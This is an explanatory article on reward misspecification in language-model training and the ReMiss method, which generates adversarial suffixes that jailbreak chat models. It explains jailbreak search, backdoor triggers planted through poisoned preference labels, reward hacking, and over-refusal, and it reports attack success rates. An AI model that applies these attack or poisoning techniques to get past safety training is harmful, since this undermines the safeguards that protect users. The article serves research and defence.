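# Adversarial Prompts for Finding and Correcting Reward Misspecification in Language Models

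## What is reward misspecification, and how can a prompt expose it?

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between what a training signal scores highly and what its designers wanted it to score highly. It matters for language models because the later stages of their training consist largely of rating the model's answers with a scoring function and making high-scoring answers more likely. If a harmful answer scores higher than a harmless one, training makes the model more likely to give the harmful answer.

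An adversarial prompt is an input that a person or program has found by searching for ways to make a model fail. The best-known kind is the jailbreak, which gets a model to produce an answer that its safety training should have prevented. In *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024) argue that a jailbreak works because, for that input, the reward behind the model's training ranks the harmful answer above the harmless one. If so, red teaming, the practice of deliberately attacking a system to find its failures, is also a way to search for errors in the reward, and the prompts it finds could be used in further training.

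### How preferences become a policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual way to turn a text predictor into a chat model. Developers first fine-tune the model on answers that people wrote as demonstrations. Annotators then pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, which is much easier than writing an ideal answer, especially for qualities like tone or harmlessness. A separate network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score any pair of prompt and response. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model, called the policy in this role, so that its answers score higher.

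The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns comparisons into scores. Write x for the prompt, y⁺ for the better response, y⁻ for the worse one and r for the reward. The probability that an annotator picks the better response depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻ | x) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Scores of 2.0 and 0.5 differ by 1.5, which gives the better response a probability of about 0.82. Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, which is the negative logarithm of this probability averaged over all the comparisons. Here the loss is 0.20. If the reward model had swapped the two scores, the loss would be 1.70, and the next training step would move the scores strongly towards the annotator's order. Adding 100 to both scores would leave the probability and the loss unchanged, so a score is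 meaningful only when compared with another score for the same prompt.

The policy's training has two aims that pull against each other. It should raise the reward of the policy's answers, and it should keep the policy close to a reference model, usually the model as it stood after the demonstrations. In symbols:

maximise over π: E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) )

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model, and E is the average over training prompts and the policy's answers to them. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Developers include the penalty because they know the reward is imperfect. Without it, the policy can drift towards answers that exploit the reward model's weak spots and help nobody, a failure called reward hacking.

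This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. A reward lead of 1.5 points multiplies the odds of one answer against another by about 4.5 when β is 1 and by about 20 when β is 0.5, whether or not the lead reflects real quality.

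### A wrong ordering at one prompt

Xie and colleagues define reward misspecification for individual prompts. If people judge response y⁺ to be better than response y⁻ for a prompt x, the reward function r is misspecified at x when r(x, y⁻) > r(x, y⁺). The definition does not depend on the average error, so a reward function can be right about nearly every prompt and still be misspecified at one. Xie and colleagues name three causes of such errors: noisy labels, deliberately poisoned labels, and prompts unlike the training data.

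Annotators get tired, misread or disagree. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran error-detection software on five public preference datasets and found suspect labels at rates from 1.44% (PKU-SafeRLHF) to 47.77% (SHP). The rate was 38.97% for HH-RLHF, an early and widely used collection of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. The flagged labels are not confirmed errors, so these rates are rough indications at best. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on curating preference data, offers a more direct check. When people without AI tools relabelled a human-verified set, they matched the original labels on 81% of uncontroversial pairs and 76% of subjective ones.

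If the errors are random, this noise does less harm than one might expect from the percentages. Suppose 30% of the labels at some prompt favour the worse response. The best Bradley–Terry fit then gives the better response a probability of 0.7 and a lead of about 0.85 points. That lead is too small, but the responses are still ranked correctly. The ranking reverses when more than half the labels at a prompt are wrong. It can also reverse when a prompt's only label is wrong and the reward model memorises it. Pan and colleagues argue that standard training leads to this sort of memorisation, and that errors cluster on complex or ambiguous prompts, where annotators disagree most.

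Poisoning needs far fewer bad labels, because the attacker chooses where they go. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), by Rando and Tramèr, describes an attack in which malicious annotators plant a secret trigger, text meant to unlock harmful answers to any prompt that contains it. Tampering with as little as 0.5% of the annotations could corrupt the reward model. For the backdoor to survive the policy's own training, however, the attackers had to poison a larger share of the data, probably more than anyone could manage in practice.

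That leaves prompts that the comparisons never covered. A reward model learns from a limited sample and picks up whatever separates good from bad answers in it, including incidental differences in style. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered the test items of RewardBench, a standard test on which leading reward models score 95% or more, in ways that should not change the ranking, such as paraphrases, typos and extra quotation marks. Rankings often flipped, and in some cases accuracy fell below chance. In the mathematics items, every correct answer happened to use one layout and every wrong answer another. Swapping the layouts cut one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Altering the safety items cut the accuracy of a reward model that the team trained in the standard way from 84.6% to 75.3%. Wu and colleagues designed all these changes by hand, without tuning them to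 any particular model, and they expect that alterations learned against a specific reward model would lower accuracy further.

In mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer, which avoids much of this problem. Liu and colleagues point out that such checks do not cover safety, helpfulness or tone, so training for those qualities still relies on learned preferences.

### Why a good fit to the data is not enough

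High accuracy on comparisons held back from training does little to guarantee that a reward model is well specified, as Liu and colleagues explain. The learned reward is a proxy for true usefulness, which nobody observes, and the policy is trained to produce answers that the proxy scores highly. These include answers scored too high by mistake as well as answers that deserve their scores. An error that is negligible on average can therefore decide the outcome if optimisation steers the policy towards it.

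Suppose the reference model gives a particular bad answer to some prompt one time in a thousand. The reward model correctly scores every other answer 0, but it gives this one 10 when it also deserves 0. Averaged over the reference model's answers, the error is 0.01 points. Yet by the exact solution above, the optimal policy gives the bad answer about 96% of the time when β is 1, about 13% when β is 2, and less than 1% when β is 5. A heavier penalty makes the bad answer rarer, but it limits real improvements just as much.

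More data of the same kind does not necessarily help either. Annotators compare answers from the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and that training then shifts the model's answers away from the ones they compared. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as distribution shift and shows that the standard procedure may miss the best policy even with unlimited training data.

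The same reasoning applies to prompts as well as answers, and prompts matter more for jailbreaks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep-learning theory, observes that a reward model can have high accuracy on held-out comparisons and still fail systematically on a subgroup of prompts. A reward model that ranks 99% of 10,000 test pairs correctly still gets 100 wrong. That may be tolerable for ordinary users, who send ordinary prompts, but an attacker chooses the prompt and needs only one that the reward model misjudges.

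### Where to search for the error

A reward scores a prompt and a response together, so a search for errors can vary either. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) keeps the prompts fixed and looks for bad responses that a reward model scores highly, to retrain it on them. Searching over responses imitates the way a policy exploits errors in its reward during training. Xie and colleagues keep a harmless and a harmful response fixed and append text to a harmful instruction until the harmful response gets the higher reward. Searching over prompts in this way imitates a user who attacks the finished model.

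The two searches also tend to be run on different models, one on the reward model and the other on the policy. A researcher with access to a separate reward model can compare its scores with human judgement. Often she has none to query. Direct preference optimisation, a widely used training method, fits the policy directly to the comparisons without building one, and released chat models have usually gone through several phases of training whose details the developer keeps private. She then has to look for errors in the reward by comparing the policy's probabilities with those of a reference model. Xie and colleagues based their measure, the reward gap, on that comparison. Rando and Tramèr's result is a reason to treat the reward model and the policy separately, since their 0.5% of poisoned labels corrupted the reward model without reliably corrupting the policy trained on it.

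### Earlier work

The idea of attacking a reward on purpose goes back at least to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei and colleagues. The paper observed that a learning system is in an adversarial relationship with its reward function, which is usually static and cannot respond. It proposed making the reward an agent that looks for situations the system rates as highly rewarding but a human rates as poor. This agent would have to be more powerful, in some sense, than the system it checks. The proposal was a single paragraph in a list of possible remedies. Bukharin and colleagues note that Amodei's team never implemented it, and that relying on human annotators as it suggests would be expensive and difficult.

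Two papers from early 2022 reported relevant experiments, though neither attacked the reward of a language model. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine deliberately faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar management and an Atari game. They then trained agents of increasing capability on these rewards. As capability increased, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell abruptly once the agent passed a certain size. In one traffic task, the faulty reward measured average speed instead of average commuting time. Small networks learned to merge cars smoothly onto the highway, but larger ones stopped the merging cars on the ramp, which kept the average speed high and left the passengers stuck. The faulty and true rewards correlated positively in most cases, so checking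 the correlation would not have revealed the problem.

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, automated the search for bad prompts. One language model wrote questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier judged whether each answer was offensive. Before any special training, the questioning model wrote half a million questions, of which 3.7%, or about 18,000, drew offensive answers. The team then trained it by reinforcement learning, with the offensiveness of the answers as its reward and a KL penalty to keep its questions varied. The rate rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions in that run contained the word "invisible", so the questioning model showed the weakness described above, a high score obtained in a narrow way. Perez and colleagues looked for failures of the policy and made no claim about the reward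 that had shaped it.

### Counting successes and refusals

Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of test instructions for which it gets a harmful answer. ASR@k allows k attempts per instruction and counts the instruction if at least one works. The choice of k can change the result greatly. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, ASR@1 would be 20% and ASR@10 about 89%. The rate also depends on how answers are judged harmful. Some researchers use simple keyword matching, typically for stock refusal phrases. Others use a classifier, but Perez and colleagues warn that a flawed classifier both raises false alarms and misses real failures.

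A model can easily achieve a low attack success rate through over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. A policy that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero. Over-refusal can also result from a misspecified reward, one that scores a refusal above a useful answer to a harmless prompt. A retrained model's attack success rate therefore means little without its refusal rate on harmless prompts.

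## How can misspecification be measured when the reward function is hidden?

An attack success rate counts harmful answers but does not show how the reward function ranked them, and outsiders seldom have a reward model to query. Xie and colleagues estimate the ranking from only the policy and a reference model, using a measure called the reward gap, or ReGap.

Two models are enough to measure misspecification because it depends on which of two answers to the same prompt scores higher, and this can be found without recovering either answer's score.

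### From the policy back to the reward

The method runs the usual training mathematics in reverse. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the exact solution of the training objective in a few lines. For one prompt x, that objective is

maximise over π: E[ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

where the average runs over the policy's own answers. Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation, and the reward can then move inside the logarithm:

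minimise over π: E[ log( π(y | x) / ( π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) ) ) ]

The denominator is the reference model's probability for each answer, scaled up or down according to the reward. These scaled values do not add up to one. Dividing them by their sum, Z(x), fixes that and gives a proper probability distribution, π*. The quantity to minimise becomes

KL( π(· | x) ‖ π*(· | x) ) − log Z(x)

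Z(x) does not depend on the policy, so training can only shrink the divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*. That is the solution quoted earlier, in which the reward multiplies the reference model's probabilities. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The first term requires only two probabilities, but the second is infeasible to compute because Z(x) sums over every answer the model could give. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens (words and word fragments), which allows roughly 10^45 ten-token answers.

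But Z(x) depends on the prompt alone. Two answers to the same prompt share the same Z(x), and subtracting one reward from the other removes it:

r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) = β · [ log( π*(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π*(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) ]

The subtraction does not change the ranking. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards lead to the same preferences and best policy if they differ only by an amount fixed for each prompt. Their training method, direct preference optimisation, puts the right-hand side of the equation into the Bradley–Terry loss, which works because the per-prompt amount cancels. Xie and colleagues apply the same equation to a model that someone else has already trained.

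They call log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) the implicit reward of an answer. With y⁺ as the harmless response and y⁻ as the harmful one, the reward gap is the difference between the two implicit rewards:

ReGap(x) = log( π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) )

They treat a value near or below zero as a sign of misspecification. The formula omits the factor β, which changes the value's scale but not its sign. In work on training models with preference data, *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) calls the same difference of log ratios, also without β, the implicit reward margin, to distinguish it from the explicit margin that a separate reward model gives.

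The derivation holds only for a policy that training has optimised perfectly, and no real policy meets that condition. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023) avoids the problem by treating any fine-tuned model as the exact optimum for one particular reward, which is β times the model's log ratio to the model it started from. Every fine-tuned model therefore has an implicit reward, even if its developer never used a reward. Because this is true by construction, it does not show whether the implicit reward resembles the one used in training.

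### Two prompts, worked through

The table gives invented probabilities for a harmless and a harmful response to one harmful instruction, first with the instruction unchanged and then with adversarial text added.

| Prompt | Reference, harmless | Reference, harmful | Policy, harmless | Policy, harmful | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.05 | +3.47 |
| Adversarial | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.60 | −0.29 |

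On the plain prompt, the harmless response is four times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, and the harmful response is one eighth as likely. Their implicit rewards are log 4 = 1.39 and log(1/8) = −2.08, a gap of 3.47 in favor of the harmless response. On the adversarial prompt, the harmless response is 1.5 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, and the harmful response is twice as likely. Their implicit rewards are log 1.5 = 0.41 and log 2 = 0.69, so the harmful response has the higher reward by 0.29.

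The Bradley–Terry formula converts these gaps into preference probabilities. If β is 1, the harmless response has a 97% probability of being preferred on the plain prompt and 43% on the adversarial one. If β is 0.1, the default in Rafailov's experiments, the probabilities are 59% and 49%. Changing β alters the strength of the preference but not its direction, so a gap of 3.47 may indicate a weaker preference in one model than in another.

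The implicit reward of a single response shouldn't be compared across the two prompts. The harmful response's value rose from −2.08 to 0.69, but Z(x) also changed with the prompt, by an unknown amount. Xie and colleagues give this as a reason for using the gap. An attacker changes the prompt at every step of the search, so any term that depends on the prompt would change too.

Real responses are much longer than those in the example, so their probabilities are tiny. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a log probability of about −69. The formula needs the total log probability of each response. Averaging over tokens is common when responses vary in length, but it would divide log Z(x) by a different number for each response, so log Z(x) would no longer cancel.

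Rearranging the definition shows how the gap relates to what the policy actually does:

log( π(y⁺ | x) / π(y⁻ | x) ) = log( π_ref(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) + ReGap(x)

The policy's preference between the two responses is the reference model's preference plus the gap. In the adversarial row, the harmful response is already three times as likely as the other under the reference model and four times as likely under the policy, so most of its lead predates alignment training.

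The gap can also have the opposite sign from the behaviour, because it measures only what training changed, while the behaviour also depends on the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the harmless response probability 0.05 and the harmful one 0.90, and the policy gives them 0.20 and 0.70. The gap is +1.64, yet the policy produces the harmful response 70% of the time, because training moved it in the right direction but not far enough. Now suppose the reference model gives the two responses 0.50 and 0.10, and the policy gives them 0.50 and 0.20. The gap is −0.69, although the harmless response is still more likely.

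The difference also doesn't measure how much probability the policy gives to other responses, because multiplying its probabilities for both responses by the same number leaves the difference unchanged. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points this out as a weakness of training on such differences. A policy that gave the two responses probabilities of 0.08 and 0.005 on the plain prompt would have the same gap of 3.47 as before, but more than 90% of its probability would be on other responses, which could also be harmful.

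### What the gap adds to target loss

Most earlier automated attacks searched for text that makes a chosen harmful response likely. They minimised the target loss, which is the negative log probability of that response, −log π(y⁻ | x). Xie and colleagues object that the attacker wants to elicit a kind of behaviour, but the loss measures the probability of only one specific response.

Their own measure contains the target loss as one of three parts. The table splits the gaps from the example accordingly.

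| Prompt | Target loss, −log π(y⁻) | Harmless response, log π(y⁺) | Reference correction, log( π_ref(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁺) ) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.00 | −0.22 | 0.69 | 3.47 |
| Adversarial | 0.51 | −1.90 | 1.10 | −0.29 |

An attacker who lowers the gap therefore makes the harmful response more likely and the harmless response less likely. Researchers call the second part an unlikelihood term. It matters because a model can assign a fair probability to the harmful text and still refuse most of the time.

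The reference correction limits how much the adversarial text can gain by making the harmless response unlikely. If the added text asks for an answer in French, an English refusal becomes improbable under the policy, even though nothing is wrong with the policy's training. The refusal also becomes improbable under the reference model, so the correction offsets the drop. In the table, the adversarial text lowers the first two parts by 4.16 in total, and the correction adds back 0.41 because some of the shift also happened in a model with no safety training.

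Without such a constraint, an unlikelihood term can grow without bound, because a log probability has no lower limit. Rafailov and colleagues saw this when they trained a model only to raise the log probability of preferred answers and lower that of rejected ones. The model could degenerate, in one case into repeating the word "when" at length. Xie's team changes the prompt rather than the model, but in both settings the easiest way to improve the score may be to make the harmless answer unlikely without producing anything coherent in its place.

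### A test on planted errors

To check the measure, Xie and colleagues needed models with a known fault. They used five from a competition that Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) describe in *Competition Report*. The organisers had fine-tuned five copies of Llama-2-7B on a public dataset of harmlessness comparisons, poisoning a quarter of the data for each copy with a different secret trigger. Following *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, they appended the trigger to a prompt and swapped the labels so that the harmful answer counted as the preferred one. In that earlier work, poisoning about 5% of the data was enough to implant a backdoor, so poisoning a quarter produced very strong backdoors.

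The triggers had a strong effect on the models' answers. The organisers scored the answers with a separate reward model, which was trained on unpoisoned data and gives high scores to safe answers. Without a trigger, the five models' average scores were between 1.88 and 3.33. With the right trigger, one model's average fell to −12.09 and the other four fell to between −5.11 and −7.44.

For each test question, Xie and colleagues sampled the harmless response from the poisoned model with the plain question, and the harmful response from the same model with its trigger appended. Llama-2-7B before any fine-tuning served as the reference model. They then kept both responses fixed, appended different suffixes to the questions, and computed the misspecification rate, the share of questions with a gap below zero:

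MR(s) = (number of questions x with ReGap(x + s) < 0) / (number of questions)

The rate was about 20% with no suffix, about 40% with the other four models' triggers, and nearly 99% with the model's own trigger.

The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because the team tested the harmful responses on the same prompts that had produced them. The log ratio of a policy to the reference model, averaged over the policy's own responses to a prompt, is the KL divergence, which cannot be negative. So the harmful response has an implicit reward that is positive on average on the triggered prompt, whatever the training did. The harmless response comes from a different prompt, so its implicit reward has no such guarantee. The test does show that the gap detects a planted error almost every time when both responses are available, but someone searching for an unknown trigger would not have the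 harmful ones.

The competition's entrants were in that position. The team that came third among twelve valid submissions took harmful responses from a poisoned model that Rando and Tramèr had released earlier, then lowered the target loss by searching for strings that made those responses likely. Its five strings scored −20.4 in total, compared with −37.7 for the real triggers and 12.0 for no trigger. The top two teams compared the five models to find the tokens that training had affected most. Rando and colleagues admit that a real auditor is unlikely to have several such models. Responses from another model might also work for measuring the reward gap, but Xie and colleagues did not try this.

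### What a 20% baseline means for a detector

The rate without any suffix is more puzzling. One in five gaps was negative, even though sampling on a plain prompt favours the harmless response, for the same reason that it favours the harmful one on the triggered prompt.

Some of these may be real errors, because reward models trained on the same dataset without poison agree with the human choice only about 73% of the time, so a policy trained with one would have learned from many wrong orderings. Others may not be errors, because the method assumes that the triggered response is worse than the plain one, which may not be true for a mild question. The choice of reference model could also contribute. In Rando and Tramèr's recipe, the KL penalty keeps the policy close to a supervised fine-tuned model, and the supervised stage also used the poisoned data. A gap measured against the original Llama-2-7B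 therefore includes whatever that stage changed. Xie and colleagues take 20% and 40% as signs that the models are "reasonably aligned", but their experiment doesn't show how much each of these explanations contributes.

Whatever its cause, a 20% false-positive rate rules out the simplest use of the measure, flagging every prompt with a negative gap. If 100 of 100,000 prompts contained the trigger, the filter would catch 99 of them but also flag about 20,000 others, so only about one flag in 200 would be correct. The actual proportion would depend on how common the trigger is in real traffic. Xie and colleagues found that the gaps for unaltered prompts from AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful instructions with a target response for each, clustered above zero on every ordinary chat model whose gaps they plotted.

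The measure is much better suited to testing a suspicious string. A researcher can append the string to several hundred questions and see how far the rate rises, and the difference between 20% and 99% is easy to see. The cut-off would still have to be well above the baseline, since the wrong triggers averaged 40% and exceeded 50% on some models. Some of that rise may not be a false alarm, because irrelevant text may make these models' answers somewhat more harmful. In the competition, random strings lowered the clean reward model's score for all five models, in one case from 2.78 to −0.50.

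### Does the gap predict which attacks work?

The second check used an ordinary chat model, Vicuna-13B, and the test instructions from AdvBench. Xie and colleagues collected adversarial prompts from their own generator, ReMiss, which they trained to lower the reward gap, and from AdvPrompter, an earlier generator trained on target loss. For each prompt, they computed the reward gap and the target loss and recorded whether the attack worked.

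They compared the measures by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, AUROC is the probability that a measure gives a randomly chosen successful attack a lower value than a randomly chosen failed one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect measure scores 1. The reward gap scored 0.97 and target loss 0.82, so the gap misorders about 3 pairs in 100 and target loss about 18. Prompts with a reward gap below zero almost always succeeded.

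Target loss was least reliable when it was low. A high loss usually meant failure, but many prompts with a loss below 0.3 also failed. A total loss of 0.3 corresponds to a probability of 0.74, and the model chose the most likely token at every step, which always reproduces a text whose probability is above one half. Presumably, then, the loss is an average over tokens, or the model produced the target text and then refused. An average loss of 0.3 over a 20-token target is a total of 6. If nearly all of that came from the first token, the model would have about a 1 in 400 chance of beginning the harmful response and would usually open with a refusal. The reward gap includes the probability of the refusal, so it is less likely to be misleading in such cases.

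The comparison covers a single target model, and the way Xie and colleagues judged success probably helped their measure. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of a list of refusal phrases such as "sorry", so an irrelevant or garbled answer counted as a success. The harmless response in the gap is the model's own answer to the plain instruction, which for AdvBench is usually a refusal. The gap therefore usually includes the probability of a refusal, which helps it predict the absence of refusal phrases. Elsewhere in the paper, the team judged attacks with LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, and with GPT-4. An AUROC based on those verdicts would be more convincing.

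The mix of prompts may also have mattered. AdvPrompter learned to produce prompts with a low target loss, so its failed prompts tend to have a low loss too, which lowers the AUROC of target loss. ReMiss's failed prompts similarly tend to have a low gap, but ReMiss fails less often on this model. Computing the AUROC separately for each generator's prompts would show how much of the difference this explains. Even so, the gap's lead of 0.15 is large, and there is good reason to expect some lead because the gap includes the competing response, which target loss ignores.

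### What the measure needs

Computing the gap requires the policy's probability for a given response. Anyone with the model's weights can calculate this without gradients by feeding in the prompt and response together and reading off the probability of each token. This isn't possible with a service that returns only text. For the closed GPT models, Xie and colleagues had to try prompts they had found with an open model instead.

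The method also requires a reference model, ideally the one from which the policy was fine-tuned, but developers do not always release it. When Rafailov and colleagues lacked the original reference model for training, they made a substitute by fine-tuning a model on the preferred answers. Xie and colleagues also used rough substitutes. Their reference for the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna was the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, so the log ratio included differences in size as well as alignment, but the AUROC was still 0.97.

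In attacks on Llama-2-7B-chat with Llama-2-7B as the reference, the success rate was 4.8% for one attempt and 10.6% for ten. With TinyLlama, a model of 1.1 billion parameters, as the reference, it was zero for one attempt and 10.6% for ten. With no reference model, both rates were zero. The test set has only 104 instructions, so 4.8% is five successes and 10.6% is eleven. These results measure attack success, so they are only indirect evidence of how accurate the gap is with a poor reference.

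Finally, the choice of response pair can decide the result. People have to agree that one response is better, and a positive gap applies only to that pair, not to the many other harmful responses the model could give. Wording may matter too. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compared implicit rewards with explicit reward models built from the same language model, data and loss. The implicit ones relied more on superficial features of the tokens and often generalised worse when the wording changed. A negative gap could therefore come from the phrasing of a refusal and have little to do with harm. To check for this, researchers can paraphrase both responses several times and see whether the sign of the gap stays the same.

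## How are prompts that expose misspecification generated, and how often do they work?

Researchers can compute the reward gap only for prompts they already have. To find new ones, Xie and colleagues built ReMiss, which generates a short suffix and adds it to the end of a harmful instruction.

### From a search to a generator

ReMiss builds each suffix one token at a time because there are too many possible suffixes to try them all. A language model proposes likely next tokens, and ReMiss scores each extended suffix by the reward gap it produces plus a penalty for unnatural text. It keeps several of the best suffixes to extend further, choosing partly at random so that it doesn't discard a promising one too early. Throughout the search, the reward gap is the difference between the reward for the dataset's harmful response and the reward for the target model's own answer to the unaltered instruction.

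The penalty is the negative log probability of the suffix under the reference model. Attacks without such a penalty often produce gibberish, which a simple perplexity filter can catch. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so a perplexity of 20 corresponds to the average uncertainty of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Gibberish suffixes can have perplexities above 90,000.

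Searching is slow, so ReMiss uses it only to make training data. A second model, the generator, starts as a copy of the reference model. For each batch of training instructions, ReMiss searches for suffixes, then fine-tunes the generator on the results. The trained generator can then write a suffix for a new instruction in seconds, without searching.

Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024) had introduced this alternation of searching and fine-tuning in *AdvPrompter*, with target loss as the score. They also tried training the generator by reinforcement learning, as Perez and colleagues had, but left it out of their main comparison because it performed too poorly. The main advantage of a generator is speed. AdvPrompter took one or two seconds per suffix, while older attacks that optimised a separate suffix for each instruction took more than 20 minutes on average. This speed makes it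 practical to try ten suffixes per instruction or to produce thousands of prompts for retraining.

ReMiss needs the weights of the reference model because the generator starts from them. It needs only gray-box access to the target model, meaning the log probabilities of given responses. It also needs a list of harmful instructions, with an example of a harmful response to each. A developer auditing its own model has all of this, and so does an outsider if the weights are public.

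### Why the search does not minimise the plain reward gap

During the search, Xie and colleagues multiply the target model's terms by a weight α. It is 75 for the two Llama chat models and 50 for the other targets. With s for the suffix, the program minimises

α · log( π(y⁺ | x + s) / π(y⁻ | x + s) ) + log( π_ref(y⁻ | x + s) / π_ref(y⁺ | x + s) ) + readability penalty

If α were 1, the first two terms would equal the reward gap. With α at 50, the reference correction has a fiftieth of its usual influence relative to the target's preference. Xie and colleagues justify this weight only by its results.

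The weight affects which prompts the search finds, because the reward gap doesn't always match the model's behaviour. In one of the invented examples in the previous section, the policy gave the harmful response 70% of the time even though the gap was +1.64. With α at 50, the first two terms add up to −59.7, so the search would strongly favour that prompt. In the other example, the gap was −0.69, but the harmless response was 2.5 times as likely as the harmful one. The sum is +44.2, so the search would discard that prompt. ReMiss therefore searches mainly for prompts at which the policy prefers the harmful response. Whether alignment training pushed that preference in the wrong direction has only a small effect on the score.

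The gaps that Xie and colleagues later measured without the weight are consistent with this. On most of the targets they plotted, the suffixes brought the gaps down from clearly positive values to around zero, and nearly half fell below zero. On Llama-2-7B-chat, every gap stayed positive, but some of the attacks succeeded. Unless those gaps were close to zero, the successful attacks jailbroke the model without exposing misspecification by the team's own measure, at least for the response pairs they compared.

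Xie and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what it contributes. They attacked Llama-2-7B-chat without a reference model, trying only to make the harmful response more likely and the harmless one less likely. ASR@10 fell from 10.6% to zero, which they attribute to the missing reference correction.

That explanation is hard to reconcile with the weight of 75. If a suffix makes the refusal equally improbable under both models, the correction cancels only 1/75 of the apparent gain, so removing it should change little. The ablation may have removed more than the correction. The reference model also supplies the readability penalty and proposes the candidate tokens, and Xie and colleagues do not specify which of these the ablated version kept, or whether it kept the weight. Without the weight, the readability penalty would count 75 times as much relative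 to the attack, which could easily make the attack fail.

The test with TinyLlama as the reference model also suggests that the exact log ratio matters less than having some model of ordinary text. ASR@10 did not change, although ASR@1 fell from five successes to none.

### Success rates on AdvBench

For each target, Xie and colleagues trained a separate generator on 60% of AdvBench's 520 pairs of instructions and responses. They used 20% for validation and the remaining 20%, or 104 instructions, for testing. They judged success by keyword matching, which inflates every method's success rate.

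Xie and colleagues compared ReMiss with AdvPrompter and two attacks from 2023, GCG and AutoDAN, that need the target model's gradients. GCG swaps tokens in a suffix and usually produces gibberish, while AutoDAN writes a readable suffix from left to right. Here, GCG and AutoDAN had to find universal suffixes, meant to work on every instruction, while ReMiss and AdvPrompter could write a different suffix for each instruction. The table gives test success rates in percent, first for ten attempts and then for one. It also includes a version of AdvPrompter that Paulus and colleagues tested but Xie and colleagues left out.

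| Target model | ReMiss | AdvPrompter | AdvPrompter, warm start | AutoDAN | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 94.2 / 48.1 | 67.5 / 19.5 | 74.7 / 23.1 | 78.4 / 23.1 | 81.2 / 29.4 |
| Vicuna-7B | 98.1 / 49.0 | 87.5 / 33.4 | 85.6 / 35.6 | 84.9 / 63.2 | 82.7 / 36.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 100.0 / 88.5 | 96.1 / 54.3 | 95.9 / 58.7 | 86.5 / 51.9 | 99.0 / 46.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.4 / 17.3 | 27.9 / 7.7 | – | – | – |
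| Llama-2-7B-chat | 10.6 / 4.8 | 7.7 / 1.0 | 46.1 / 12.5 | 2.1 / 1.0 | 2.1 / 1.0 |

Of the five target models, Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024 and the other four in 2023. Xie and colleagues posted the first version of their paper in June 2024 and the last in April 2025, so the rates don't directly measure how often the prompts work on newer models.

ReMiss beats the standard AdvPrompter on every target. Its lead is clearest on Vicuna-13B, and is also large on Mistral-7B with one attempt, where ReMiss succeeds 88.5% of the time and AdvPrompter 54.3%. With ten attempts on Mistral-7B, nearly every method succeeds on nearly every instruction, so that comparison is not very informative. On Vicuna-7B with one attempt, AutoDAN beats ReMiss by 63.2% to 49.0%, even though AutoDAN's suffixes can't adapt to the instruction.

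The results for Llama-2-7B-chat do not support the claim by Xie and colleagues that ReMiss achieves state-of-the-art success rates. With ten attempts, ReMiss succeeds on 11 instructions and the standard AdvPrompter on about 8, but on the training instructions AdvPrompter leads by 17.6% to 14.7%. A warm-started version of AdvPrompter does far better than either. Paulus and colleagues trained it first on suffixes that worked against Vicuna-13B and then on Llama-2-7B-chat, which raised ASR@10 from 7.7% to 46.1% without changing the objective. A warm start might help ReMiss just as much, but Xie and colleagues did not report one.

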